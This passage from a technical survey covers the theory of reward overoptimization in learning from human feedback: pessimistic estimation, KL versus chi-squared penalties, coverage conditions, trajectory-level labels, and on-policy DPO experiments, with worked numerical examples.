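Overoptimization occurs when a policy scores well under the reward model but poorly under the true reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) asks whether this happens because the data lack the necessary information or because existing algorithms use the data poorly. For b and c, the data lack the information. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example where the algorithm is the cause.

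Their learner sees n comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The true reward is θ⋆ᵀφ for a known d-dimensional feature vector φ, and the learner picks the θ that makes the comparisons most likely. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root mean squared error of the learned reward differences, averaged over the compared pairs, is at most of order

√( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) )

The number γ is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve over the possible reward differences. It is about 0.1 if rewards can differ by up to 2, and about 0.007 if they can differ by up to 5. When the difference is near 5, the better response nearly always wins, so the result gives little information about the size of the difference.

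The reward model is therefore accurate on its data when n is large, but the policy may still be bad. The example has one prompt with four responses. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3. The true coefficients for the two features that matter are −1 and 0.1. Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so the n − 1 comparisons determine its coefficient. The only evidence about the first feature is the single comparison between responses 2 and 3, whose rewards are −1 and 0.

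Response 2 wins that comparison with probability 27%. If it does, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the first coefficient is the largest value the class allows. The values below are for n = 10,000, assuming the estimate of the second coefficient is exactly right.

| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward | Penalty | Learned reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 5.00 | −3.54 |
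| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 5.00 | −3.64 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The greedy policy gives response 1 and has a regret of 1. Yet the mean squared error on the compared pairs is only about 0.0006, because one comparison in 10,000 involves the first feature. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The expected regret stays near 0.27 for large n because the data always contain only one comparison between responses 2 and 3.

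### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The remedy of Zhu and colleagues is to consider every θ in a confidence set around the estimate and judge each policy by its lowest value in that set. For a single response, this amounts to subtracting the penalty

radius · √( (φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v) )

where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the compared pairs. The vector v is a baseline, which the formula needs because comparisons only determine differences in reward. Suppose a prompt has two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). No comparison between them contains any information about the first coefficient, so with v = 0 both responses have an infinite penalty. With v = (1, 0), the first coefficient drops out and both penalties are finite.

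In the table, v is the feature vector of response 3, and the radius is 5/√n, or 0.05. The pessimistic policy gives response 4, the best one. As n grows, the penalty for response 4 shrinks, while the penalties for responses 1 and 2 stay near 5. With 100 comparisons, the penalty for response 4 is 0.5, so the policy gives response 3 and has a regret of 0.1.

The general guarantee is that regret is at most of order

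Λ · √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) )

where Λ² is the class-relative coverage of the best policy's average feature vector, measured from the baseline. In the example, Λ is about 1. The coverage of the greedy policy does not appear in the bound, although for response 1 it is about 10,000.

In the three-part split of the regret, pessimism removes the error under the learner's own policy, because Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) is at most zero when Ĵ(π) is a lower bound on the true value of every policy π. Pessimism cannot remove the error under the best policy, J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆), and the penalty can as much as double that error.

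The two cases of the misjudged rare response illustrate the difference. The method of Lee and colleagues subtracts a penalty of e√(C(π) − 1), where e is the root mean squared error after centring. The penalty is about 1 for the rare response and 0.001 for the common one. If the model overrates the rare response, the method picks the common one and the regret is zero, but if the model underrates the rare response, the penalty lowers its score further and the regret is still 0.99.

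Pessimism also depends on a valid estimate of how wrong the reward model could be. With a radius of 0.01 instead of 0.05, response 1 in the table has a penalty of only 1 and a score of 0.46, so the policy picks it after all. Lee and colleagues point out that the penalty has to account for the error of the best function in the class, and the learner usually does not know that error.

Neural networks present greater difficulties. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound includes a term for the reward function's curvature that does not shrink as n grows. They acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks, and suggest substituting a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is too weak for this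 purpose.

### A matching lower bound

Zhu and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem where the best policy's coverage is at most Λ². Their construction has d/3 prompts with three responses each. Response 3 has reward 0, response 2 has a known positive reward, and response 1 has a reward either Δ higher or Δ lower than response 2's. Whether it is higher or lower is hidden and can differ between prompts. Every comparison in the data is between response 3 and one of the other two, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve response 1.

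With d = 30, Λ = 10 and n = 1,000,000, each of the 10 prompts has 100,000 comparisons, of which 2,000 involve response 1. The hardest gap Δ is of order Λ√(d/(3n)), or about 0.03. Response 1's win rate against response 3 differs by about 1.6 percentage points depending on whether response 1 is better or worse than response 2, and the standard error of that rate is 1.1 points. The learner will therefore often misjudge which of responses 1 and 2 is better, and each mistake adds regret Δ on one of the 10 prompts.

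Pessimistic maximum likelihood is therefore optimal up to constants for linear rewards with a fixed range. The bounds do not show how regret must depend on that range, because γ appears only in the upper bound.

### Faster rates with a KL penalty

In practice, developers rarely maximize the learned reward alone. They usually subtract the KL penalty described earlier, and the reference policy π_ref is typically the language model before this stage of training. The objective is then

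J_η(π) = E[r⋆] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A larger η means a weaker penalty. If the learner uses r̂ in place of r⋆, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(η · r̂) and rescales the results to sum to one.

The penalty only prevents overoptimization if it is strong enough. In the earlier example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, a language model gives a bad output one time in a thousand, and the reward model scores bad outputs at +1 and good ones at 0. The share of bad outputs after optimization is as follows.

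| η | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 0.3% | 2% | 13% | 52% | 96% |

Half of the outputs are bad when η is ln(999), about 6.9. If the error is ten times as rare, this threshold rises by only 2.3.

When the goal is J_η itself, small errors cost much less. The regret on this objective is exactly KL(π̂ ‖ π_η)/η, where π_η is the best policy for J_η. Near π_η, this divergence grows with the square of the change in the policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues derive the bound

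regret ≤ (η/2) · C′ · (variance of r⋆ − r̂ on the data)

Halving the root mean squared error therefore reduces the bound to a quarter of its value, whereas it halves the bound for the unpenalized reward. C′ is the largest coverage coefficient among policies that are optimal for a mixture of r̂ and r⋆. In the example with η = 3, C′ is about 20 and the bound is 0.12, while the actual regret is 0.03.

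Pessimism makes these intermediate policies irrelevant. Suppose r̂ is at or below r⋆ everywhere. Moving from r⋆ towards r̂ shifts probability away from the responses that r̂ underrates most, so the mean squared error is highest under π_η itself. Zhao and colleagues use this to show that data covering π_η alone are enough to reach a regret of ε on J_η with on the order of

η · D² · ln N / ε

samples, where N is the effective size of the reward class and D² is the class-relative coverage of π_η. Earlier results with a rate of 1/ε needed full coverage. With η = 5, D² = 100, ln N = 14 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 700,000 samples, compared with 14 million for D² · ln N / ε². They also prove a lower bound of order min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · C · ln N, where C is the ordinary coverage coefficient of π_η.

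Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, determine the best possible rate for S prompts and A responses without a restricted class, up to logarithmic factors. The regret is of order

min( ηSAC/n, √(SAC/n) )

If SAC = 10,000 and n is a million, both expressions equal 0.1 at η = 10. With η = 2, the regret is of order 0.02. Ji and colleagues also list an earlier method without pessimism that achieves the 1/n rate, but with an extra factor of e^η, which is about 150 at η = 5 and 22,000 at η = 10.

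The factor A is absent from the rate √(C/n) for bandits without a penalty because C has a different meaning when several responses tie for best. Suppose 30 responses are equally common in the data and 10 of them are equally good. A policy that always gives the same one of the 10 has a coefficient of 30. The KL penalty makes the best policy spread its probability over all 10. This lowers the coefficient to about 3 but doesn't make a good response easier to find.

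Other penalties have similar guarantees. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a 1/ε rate with the two policies in the KL term swapped. For penalties with stronger curvature, such as the chi-squared divergence, Zhao and colleagues' proof requires neither pessimism nor a coverage assumption, because the penalty keeps both the best and the learned policy close to π_ref.

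These faster rates apply only to the penalized objective, not to the true reward. For any comparator π, the shortfall in true reward is at most the regret on J_η plus KL(π ‖ π_ref)/η. If C(π) = 1,000, the second term can be as large as 6.9/η, so keeping it below 0.1 may require η of about 69. With η that large, nearly all the outputs in the example of Dandapanthula and colleagues are bad unless the learner uses pessimism. Choosing η to balance a regret of order ηC/n against a penalty of order (ln C)/η gives a total of order √(C ln C / n), which is the slower rate again.

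Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a related lower bound for comparisons between responses from a fixed base policy. Any method needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to estimate the target policy's parameters to within ε. C compares how much the features vary under the two policies, and in the hardest problems it grows exponentially with the distance between their parameters. If the learner can instead request comparisons between responses from its current policy, on the order of C · ln(1/ε) are enough, because each round of labels covers the target better than the last. For ε = 0.01, omitting constants, this is 4.6C comparisons instead of 10,000C.

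## Rewards learned from whole trajectories and from comparisons

In a one-step episode, a label for the episode is also a label for the action. In longer episodes, people often judge only the outcome, such as whether a patient recovered or which of two completed attempts was better. The learner still has to choose an action at every step, so it has to use labels of whole trajectories to infer how much each action contributed.

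Suppose an episode has two steps, each with actions a and b, and the return is the sum of the two steps' rewards. If the trajectories ab and ba both return 1 and bb returns 0, then aa must return 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. But if the data contain only ab and ba, aa could return 2 and bb 0, or the reverse. If the return can be any function of the trajectory, the returns of three trajectories give no information about the fourth. Comparisons contain less information than scores because they depend only on differences in return.

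### Pessimism with comparisons of trajectories

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner with N comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The probability that people prefer one trajectory to the other depends on the difference in return, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The return can be any function from a known class and can depend on the whole trajectory, so the best policy may have to remember everything that has happened in the episode.

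Their algorithm, FREEHAND, finds the reward function that makes the comparisons most likely and keeps every function that explains them almost as well. If J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π under reward function r, the algorithm outputs

π̂ = argmax over π of min over r of [ J_r(π) − average of r over reference trajectories ]

The reference trajectories can be those in the data. The subtraction plays the same role as the baseline in the penalty of Zhu and colleagues. The shortfall against any target policy is then at most of order

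C_r · κ · √( ln 𝒩 / N )

where 𝒩 is the effective size of the reward class and κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the preference curve. C_r measures coverage. Each function in the class predicts differences in return with some error, and C_r compares two versions of this error. One is the average error when one trajectory comes from the target policy and the other from the reference. The other is the root mean squared error on the compared pairs. C_r is the largest ratio of the first to the second over the class.

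If the target policy produced the reference trajectories, C_r is zero. So when the data serve as the reference, the output policy is, with high probability, at least as good as the policy that produced the data. For other targets, C_r is at most the square root of the trajectory coefficient, the largest ratio of how often the target policy produces a trajectory to how often the data contain it. When the transitions are also unknown, Zhan and colleagues add a second confidence set for them, and ordinary state-action coverage is enough for that part.

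Trajectory coverage is much more demanding than state-action coverage. If the data come from choosing between two actions at random for 20 steps, each action makes up half the records at its step, but each sequence of 20 actions makes up only one in 1,048,576 trajectories.

### A trajectory that never appears

Zhan and colleagues prove that state-action coverage is not enough in their setting. Their example has one state, and only the last two of the H steps affect the return. The data contain two trajectories, one ending in ab and the other in ba. When C = 2, the trajectories are equally common, so each action makes up half the records at each of the last two steps. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0.

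| Last two actions | In the data | Return if a is good | Return if b is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | yes | 1 | 1 |
| ba | yes | 1 | 1 |
| aa | no | 2 | 0 |
| bb | no | 0 | 2 |

In both environments, each comparison is equally likely to favor either trajectory. The returns of any policy in the two environments add up to 2, while the best returns add up to 4, so the regret is at least 1 in one of them, however many comparisons there are. Knowing the exact return of each trajectory would not help either, because both recorded trajectories have a return of 1 in both environments. If the data included the reward of each step, a single trajectory would be enough to identify the good action.

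A second theorem shows that regret must also grow with the trajectory coefficient C_tr, and that for large N regret is at least of order √((C_tr − 1)/N). The environments in this proof differ only in the return of one complete trajectory, so the problem is the same as the bandit with a rarely tried arm, except that a trajectory replaces the arm. When trajectories have more than one step, such a return is not a sum of per-step rewards.

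*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Zhan and colleagues as showing that offline learning from preferences requires trajectory coverage. This claim is too broad, because the example with ab and ba depends on an unusual way of collecting the data.

### When covering each step is enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that under standard coverage assumptions, learning from outcomes is harder than learning from per-step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in the horizon H. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) finds the exact dependence on H for whole-trajectory scores and extends the approach to comparisons.

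Both papers rely on an inequality about errors in the learned rewards. Let G be the total error on a trajectory, meaning its learned return minus its true return. For a policy π with state-action coefficient C(π), the version for comparisons is

(average of G under π − average of G in the data)² ≤ H · C(π) · variance of G in the data

The reason is easiest to see with one state per step. If the logging policy chooses each action independently of the earlier ones, the variance of G is the sum of the variances at the individual steps, so errors at different steps cannot cancel each other throughout the data. A small variance of G therefore means the error at each step varies little between the recorded actions, and state-action coverage limits how much worse it can be under π.

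In the example with ab and ba, suppose the true rewards favour a and the learned rewards favour b. The error at each of the last two steps is −1 for a and +1 for b, so its variance is 1 at each step. In the data the two errors always have opposite signs, so G is always 0. If a policy had chosen the actions at these two steps independently, with the same frequencies, half of the trajectories would have ended in aa or bb, with G equal to −2 or +2.

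Two assumptions together explain why the papers' results differ. Ren and Xie assume that the return is a sum of per-step rewards and that a Markov policy, whose choices depend only on the current state and step, collected the data. In the example of Zhan and colleagues, the return is such a sum, but the policy is not Markov, because the last action is always the opposite of the one before even though the state never changes. Ren and Xie also assume that the learner's function classes are realizable and complete for every policy and every candidate reward, but this does not explain the difference, since small classes with these properties exist in the example.

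Neither of the two assumptions is enough without the other:

| Return | How the data were collected | Is state-action coverage enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of per-step rewards | One Markov policy | Yes |
| Sum of per-step rewards | Any distribution over trajectories | No, even with unlimited data |
| Product of per-step rewards | One Markov policy | No, it can take on the order of 2^H trajectories |

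Adding the previous action to the state would make the example's logging policy Markov. The best policy would then choose a in the state "previous action a". The data do not contain this state-action pair, so the best policy's state-action coefficient would be infinite.

The same point makes the result less useful for language models. If each word is an action, the state is usually the whole text so far. Each state-action pair at the last step then corresponds to exactly one complete trajectory, so the state-action coefficient equals the trajectory coefficient. Replacing the trajectory coefficient with the state-action coefficient helps only when different histories lead to the same state.

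### The cost of one score per trajectory

The algorithm of Ren and Xie, called OPAC, learns per-step rewards and a value function at the same time. For the current policy, it looks for a pair that roughly satisfies the Bellman equation, predicts the trajectory scores well and gives the policy a low value relative to the data. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values and repeats the procedure. With n scored trajectories and enough repetitions, the regret is at most of order

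H² · √(C/n)

up to logarithmic factors, where C is the state-action coefficient of the best policy. This means that on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories are enough for a regret of ε. The lower bound has the same dependence on H and n: for large H and n ≥ 64H², every algorithm has a regret of at least order H²/√n on some problem with C at most 2. Reaching regret ε can therefore take on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories. Ren and Xie compare this with a known lower bound of order H³/ε² for data with per-step rewards.

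Their hard instance has one state per step, so there are no transition probabilities to learn. At each step, one of two actions has a mean reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, and the better action can differ from step to step. The logging policy chooses actions at random. Each trajectory receives a score of H with probability equal to its expected return divided by H, and a score of 0 otherwise.

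Suppose H = 20 and n = 160,000. At each step, the learner compares the average scores after its two actions. The true difference is Δ, but each score has a standard deviation of about 10, so the standard error of the difference is 0.05. If Δ is also 0.05, the learner picks the wrong action at about 16% of the steps, so its regret is about 20 × 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.16. In general, the standard error is H/√n. The hardest Δ is of the same order, and mistakes can occur at all H steps, so the regret is of order H²/√n.

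Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor to compressing H rewards into a single score, but in this case the noise in the score matters just as much. The following table shows what would happen with other labels if each step's reward were a separate random 0 or 1. The last column omits constants.

| Label | Standard error for one step | Order of regret | Trajectories for H = 20 and a regret of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
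| Reward at every step | 1/√n | H/√n | 400 |
| Sum of the separate rewards | √(H/n) | H^(3/2)/√n | 8,000 |
| Score of 0 or H | H/√n | H²/√n | 160,000 |

Adding up the rewards multiplies the number of trajectories needed by H, and the all-or-nothing score multiplies it by H again. Learning from a score that adds up independent judgments of each step would therefore take fewer trajectories than the bound suggests.

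### Comparisons instead of scores

With comparisons, OPAC fits a Bradley–Terry model to pairs of trajectories instead of fitting scores. The leading term of the guarantee is H²√(C/n) again, but multiplied by √(1 + 1/α), where

α = (γ²/2) · smallest slope of the curve σ over differences of up to γH

The number γ determines how strongly preferences depend on the difference in return. Ren and Xie treat γ and H as fixed, which hides how large this factor can be. With γ = 1 and H = 20, it is about 31,000, because the preference curve is almost flat at a difference of 20. A smaller γ makes the comparisons less one-sided but noisier. Even at the best γ, the factor is about 2H, or 43 in this example, so the guarantee grows at least as fast as H³. Ren and Xie do not give a lower bound for comparisons, so a better method may avoid this factor.

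The guarantee of Zhan and colleagues has a similar weakness, since κ is about 485 million if returns range from 0 to 20. They therefore also analyse comparisons between two actions in the same state. They assume that people prefer the action with the higher optimal value, and the differences between these values can be much smaller than the range of returns. The learner then needs coverage only at each step, but near ties between actions must be rare. If the best action is always better by a fixed amount, the number of comparisons needed falls from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. However, people have to judge what an action is worth if the best possible actions follow it.

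### Tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds

In many tasks, one mistake spoils the result. For example, a single invalid step makes a proof invalid. Ren and Xie model this by giving each step a reward of 0 or 1 and defining the return as the product of the rewards.

Their example again has one state per step, two actions and a logging policy that chooses at random. An episode succeeds only if all H actions match a hidden sequence. The best policy always succeeds, and its state-action coefficient is 2. A recorded trajectory succeeds with probability 1/2^H, and a failure rules out only one sequence.

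With H = 20, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences. Even with 100,000 recorded trajectories, the chance that one of them succeeded is only about 9%. Otherwise, the learner has to guess among more than 900,000 remaining sequences, so its worst-case regret is about 0.91 out of 1. The theorem's bound is lower but simpler:

worst-case regret ≥ ¼ · (1 − n/2^(H−1))

Every algorithm needs at least 2^(H−2) trajectories to get the regret below 1/8, which is 262,144 for H = 20 and about 275 billion for H = 40. If every step had its own label, a single trajectory would be enough to find the whole sequence of correct actions, because there are only two actions and each label shows whether the recorded one was correct.

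The problem resembles the combination locks of Xiao and colleagues. In a lock, a wrong action leads to a dead end, so the last state of the chain is rare in the data and the best policy has an exponentially large coefficient. Here, however, the state records only the step number, so the coefficient stays at 2 and does not reflect the difficulty. As with the locks, data from a competent policy would help.

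Ren and Xie also prove a positive result for some returns that are not sums, provided that differences in the per-step rewards produce noticeable differences in both the trajectory scores and the Bellman updates. For the scores, they measure this by the ratio of the squared reward differences, summed over the steps, to the squared score difference. In the hidden-sequence example, two opposite sequences differ at every step but give different scores on only two of the 2^H trajectories. The ratio is therefore at least H · 2^(H−1), or about 10 million for H = 20.

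### Comparisons sampled from the base policy

Comparisons can be uninformative even in one-step episodes, as Kim and colleagues show with a lower bound for comparisons from a fixed base policy. In their construction, the base policy strongly favours one of d responses. The target policy, which maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, is nearly uniform over all d.

Suppose there are ten responses and the base policy gives one of them e⁷ times the probability of each of the others. The most likely response then makes up 99.2% of the samples, and every other response makes up about 0.09%. About 98.4% of the comparisons are between the most likely response and itself, so they provide no information. Each of the other responses appears in only about 181 of 100,000 comparisons. It would appear about 20,000 times if the same number of responses were sampled from the target policy, which gives each response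 a probability of 10%. The coverage coefficient C is 10%/0.09%, or about 110.

Kim and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the target policy and the learned one is at least of order C/n, as long as C/n is below 1/d². The usual rate without a coverage problem is 1/n, so n comparisons from the base policy are about as informative as n/C ordinary ones. If another language model produced the responses, C measures that model's coverage instead. The result also gives a lower bound on regret for the penalized objective, but a policy can differ from the target and still have a high unpenalized reward.

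### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

In the on-policy alternative, the learner uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to update the policy after each round of comparisons. DPO fits the Bradley–Terry model to the policy's own probabilities instead of training a separate reward model. In the example, suppose the first round reduces the favourite's advantage from a factor of e⁷ to e². Each of the other responses then makes up 6.1% of the next samples, and C falls from 110 to 1.6.

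The first round still needs on the order of C comparisons, because the base policy must produce some of the rare responses before the learner can find out about them. The total of C · ln(1/ε) given earlier leaves out a term. The full result of Kim and colleagues is of order

max{ R²/ε², C · ln(R/ε) }

where R bounds the distance between the parameters of the base and target policies. The term R²/ε² is due to the noise in the labels, which remains even with perfect coverage. The advantage of fresh comparisons is that C no longer multiplies 1/ε². For ten responses and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and the dependence on d, the numbers are:

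| R | C | Comparisons from the base policy | Fresh comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 110 | 1.1 million | 490,000 |
| 14 | 120,000 | 1.2 billion | 2 million |

Fresh comparisons therefore save little when the base policy is already close to the target, and a great deal when it is far away.

Kim and colleagues also describe a method for which the number of comparisons needed does not depend on C. Half of the comparisons come from the current policy, and the other half use prompts and responses chosen in advance so that their features vary in every direction. Two rounds with on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons each are enough. The method assumes that rewards are linear in known features, and it requires a separate calculation for every prompt. People also have to label responses that the current policy might never produce.

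### Experiments with language models

Kim and colleagues first tested DPO on summarizing posts from the TL;DR dataset, using a model with 1.4 billion parameters. A larger reward model labelled the pairs of summaries. The on-policy version trained on newly generated and labelled summaries in each of five rounds, while the off-policy version trained on the first round's data five times. Over five runs each, the on-policy version did much better, and the off-policy version stopped improving or got worse after its first pass.

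In a second experiment, they trained the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, again with labels from a reward model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates, in percent, against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. Before this training, the model scored 32.0. The off-policy results were measured after three passes for the first two methods and five for REBEL.

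| Method | Off-policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with correction | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

Preference distillation uses the reward model's predicted probability of each preference instead of a label for a single winner. REBEL fits changes in the policy's probabilities directly to differences in the learned reward.

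Consistent with the theory, later rounds improved on training with one fixed set of responses. But the on-policy versions also received a new batch of labels in every round, so they had more labels as well as better-placed ones. The summarization experiment does not separate these two advantages, since its off-policy version used a single batch. Reward models provided the labels, so the experiments also do not show whether fresh comparisons correct a reward model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues note that the learned preferences converge to those of whoever provides the labels.

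REBEL's decline after the third round illustrates another risk, which is that the policy can drift far from the base policy over many rounds. REBEL penalizes changes only from the previous round's policy, so K rounds with the same penalty have the same effect as one round with a penalty K times weaker. In the earlier example, where one output in a thousand was bad and the reward model overrated it, five rounds at η = 1 would raise the share of bad outputs from 0.3% after the first round to 13%. Kim and colleagues' correction subtracts part of the reward that the policy has already absorbed, and with it the win rate rose in every round. However, REBEL's decline was only 0.9 points, and the chat model's results have no error bars.

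## Whether any reward-learning method can escape

New comparisons help because they label trajectories that the current policy produces. In many applications, only labels are scarce. A language model can easily write any number of responses, and a simulated robot can easily run any number of episodes, but every human judgment takes someone's time. A reward learner in this setting can run any policy to see what it does, and lacks only the rewards. Most of the lower bounds assume a learner that cannot run policies, so some of them may not apply here.

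### What unlabelled rollouts can settle

A rollout is an episode that the learner runs itself, and we assume that it shows states and actions but no rewards. The classification below is inferred from how the constructions work and is not a theorem in any of the papers.

The hidden-subset construction of Foster and colleagues is no longer hard for a learner that can run rollouts, because repeated rollouts of the gamble show how often it leads to X, and the data already contain the rewards in W, X and Y. In the layered version, policies can reach the unlabelled state Z, but so rarely that its reward hardly affects the return.

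The hidden-group families of Liu and colleagues differ in rewards as well as transitions, because either x or y can be the good action in s_A. A learner with rollouts can still succeed on them without knowing which of the two is good, because rollouts reveal which action leads to s_B, and the data contain the reward for choosing z there.

In other constructions, all the candidate environments have the same transitions. The untried arm has no transitions to observe, and the learner knows the tree's transitions from the start. The combination lock's two environments share the same chain and differ only in the reward at the end. With rollouts, the learner can reach the end any number of times but never sees that reward.

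The last column of the table gives the number of new labels that would solve each problem once the learner can also run policies.

| Construction | Do rollouts solve it? | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Untried arm | No | 1 |
| Tree, depth 20, ε = 0.1 | No | on the order of 100 million |
| Combination lock, ε = 0.1 | No | at least about 20, at the end of the chain |
| Linear values, unknown rewards | No | 1, in the first special state |
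| Linear values, unknown transitions | Yes | 0 |
| Zanette's hidden vector w | No | 1, for the action w |
| Hidden subset | Yes | 0 |
| Hidden groups | Yes | 0 |
| Trajectories ab and ba | No | 1, for aa or bb |
| Hidden sequence of 20 actions | No | up to about a million, if each label covers a whole trajectory |

A problem that rollouts alone don't solve can still be solved with few labels. In most of these cases, the learner can tell which label it needs. The tree and the hidden sequence remain hard because nothing indicates where the one informative label is.

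Rollouts also remove the need for Bellman completeness. By running a policy, the learner can estimate its return J_r(π) under any candidate reward function r. If it applies policy-centred pessimism to the set of reward functions that fit the labels, and the set includes the true one, its shortfall against a comparator π is at most

max over r in the set of [ J(π) − J_r(π) ]

This is small if the labels, together with the reward class, determine the comparator's return. No assumption about value functions is necessary.

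### Linear values and linear rewards

Wang and colleagues' multiplying-error instance remains hard with rollouts only because it assumes linear values but not linear rewards. If rewards were also linear, the learner might be able to use labelled states to infer rewards in unlabelled ones.

Before the last level, every ordinary state-action pair has a reward of 0, and the feature vectors of these pairs are the d coordinate directions. If the reward at such a level were linear in the features, all d coefficients would have to be 0, and the special state would have a reward of 0 too. But in the construction with d = 8 and H = 10, the special state of level 1 has a reward of 1/2 in one of the environments, so this instance could not exist if per-step rewards had to be linear.

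If rewards are linear and the learner has unlimited rollouts, the problem becomes ten separate regressions. Because the transitions are known, errors no longer pass from one level's labels to the next. With about a million labels per level, each regression has a standard error of at most 0.003, so the total error is at most about 0.03, compared with 1.4 for least-squares policy evaluation in the original instance. Assuming linear rewards also rules out the two-state discounted example, because state A has a reward of 0 and a nonzero feature, so the reward in state B would have to be 0 as well.

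Rollouts do defeat the variant with known rewards and uncertain transitions, because the learner can run the target policy and add up the rewards.

In reward learning, it matters whether the function class describes rewards or values, because a class of reward functions can rule out environments that a class of value functions allows. Developers who fit reward models already use a class of reward functions, but it helps only if it contains the true reward.

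### Changing the goal, the assumption or the data

If two environments produce the same labels and the same rollouts but require different policies, no learning rule can do well in both. The learner needs a different goal, an assumption that excludes one of the environments, or another label.

A weaker comparator changes the goal from matching the best policy overall to matching the best policy that the labels cover. Pessimistic methods can do this, but they miss opportunities outside that coverage, as with the untried arm. This trade-off is reasonable when the data come from competent people and mistakes are dangerous, but poor when the purpose of learning is to improve on current practice.

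Assuming a more restrictive reward class rules out more environments, as assuming linear rewards did for responses that are both detailed and technical. But we can't use the labels to check whether the assumption holds for the unlabelled responses.

New labels are the only option that adds information about rewards. The number needed ranges from one to exponentially many, as the table shows. Rollouts reduce this number by showing which unlabelled responses or states the policy would reach, so people need not label the rest.

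Regularization adds no information, and what it achieves depends heavily on the form of the penalty.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

Suppose a policy always gives a response that makes up a fraction q of the data. Its KL divergence from the data policy is ln(1/q). If the reward model has root mean squared error e on the data, its error on that response can be as large as e/√q. When q falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the KL divergence only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8, while the possible error grows by a factor of about 32.

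Huang and colleagues use this weakness in a counterexample with two equally likely prompts and four responses, a₀ to a₃. The learner has n comparisons, and the data policy gives a₀ with probability 1/2, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise. On the first prompt, a₀ is slightly better than the rest. On the second, a₀ has reward 1/2, one of a₁ and a₂ has reward 1, and the other responses have reward 0. The reward class contains only two functions, one in which a₁ has reward 1 on the second prompt and one in which a₂ does.

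In about 37% of datasets, no comparison on the second prompt involves a₁ or a₂. Both functions then fit equally well, so the learner may choose the wrong one. No method can reliably find the good rare response from such data. But a₀ makes up half the data, so a method with a single-policy guarantee should do nearly as well as a₀.

The table shows the effect of a KL penalty when the learner has chosen the wrong function, with n = 1,000,000 and an advantage of 0.05 for a₀ on the first prompt. A larger η means a weaker penalty.

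| η | Worse responses, first prompt | Overrated response, second prompt | Average shortfall against a₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 0.01% | 0.011 |
| 16 | 31% | 0.3% | 0.009 |
| 20 | 27% | 2% | 0.012 |
| 25 | 22% | 21% | 0.058 |
| 30 | 18% | 77% | 0.196 |

A strong penalty stops the policy from using the small, well-supported advantage on the first prompt, but a weak one lets it follow the reward model's mistake on the second. The argument requires both prompts because, with only the second, an η of about 14 would keep the shortfall near 0.001.

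In general, with n comparisons, the shortfall is at least a constant when η is above 2 ln n, and at least of order 1/ln n otherwise. Halving the 1/ln n bound requires squaring the number of comparisons. The theorem applies to DPO and to a variant that adds a term for imitating the data. Another algorithm can solve the problem, so the theorem is not a minimax lower bound.

### A penalty that grows with the error

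That algorithm replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. Up to constants, this means subtracting β · C_avg(π), where

C_avg(π) = average of π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x) over the policy's own responses

and π_ref is the data policy. The coverage coefficient is the largest value of the same ratio, so C_avg never exceeds it. For a policy that always gives a response with frequency q, the penalty is β/q, which for rare responses grows faster than the possible error of e/√q.

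The guarantee follows from the three-part split of the regret. Under any policy, the average error of the reward model is at most e√C_avg(π). Since π̂ maximizes the learned reward minus the penalty, its shortfall against a comparator π is at most

e√C_avg(π) + βC_avg(π) + [ e√C_avg(π̂) − βC_avg(π̂) ]

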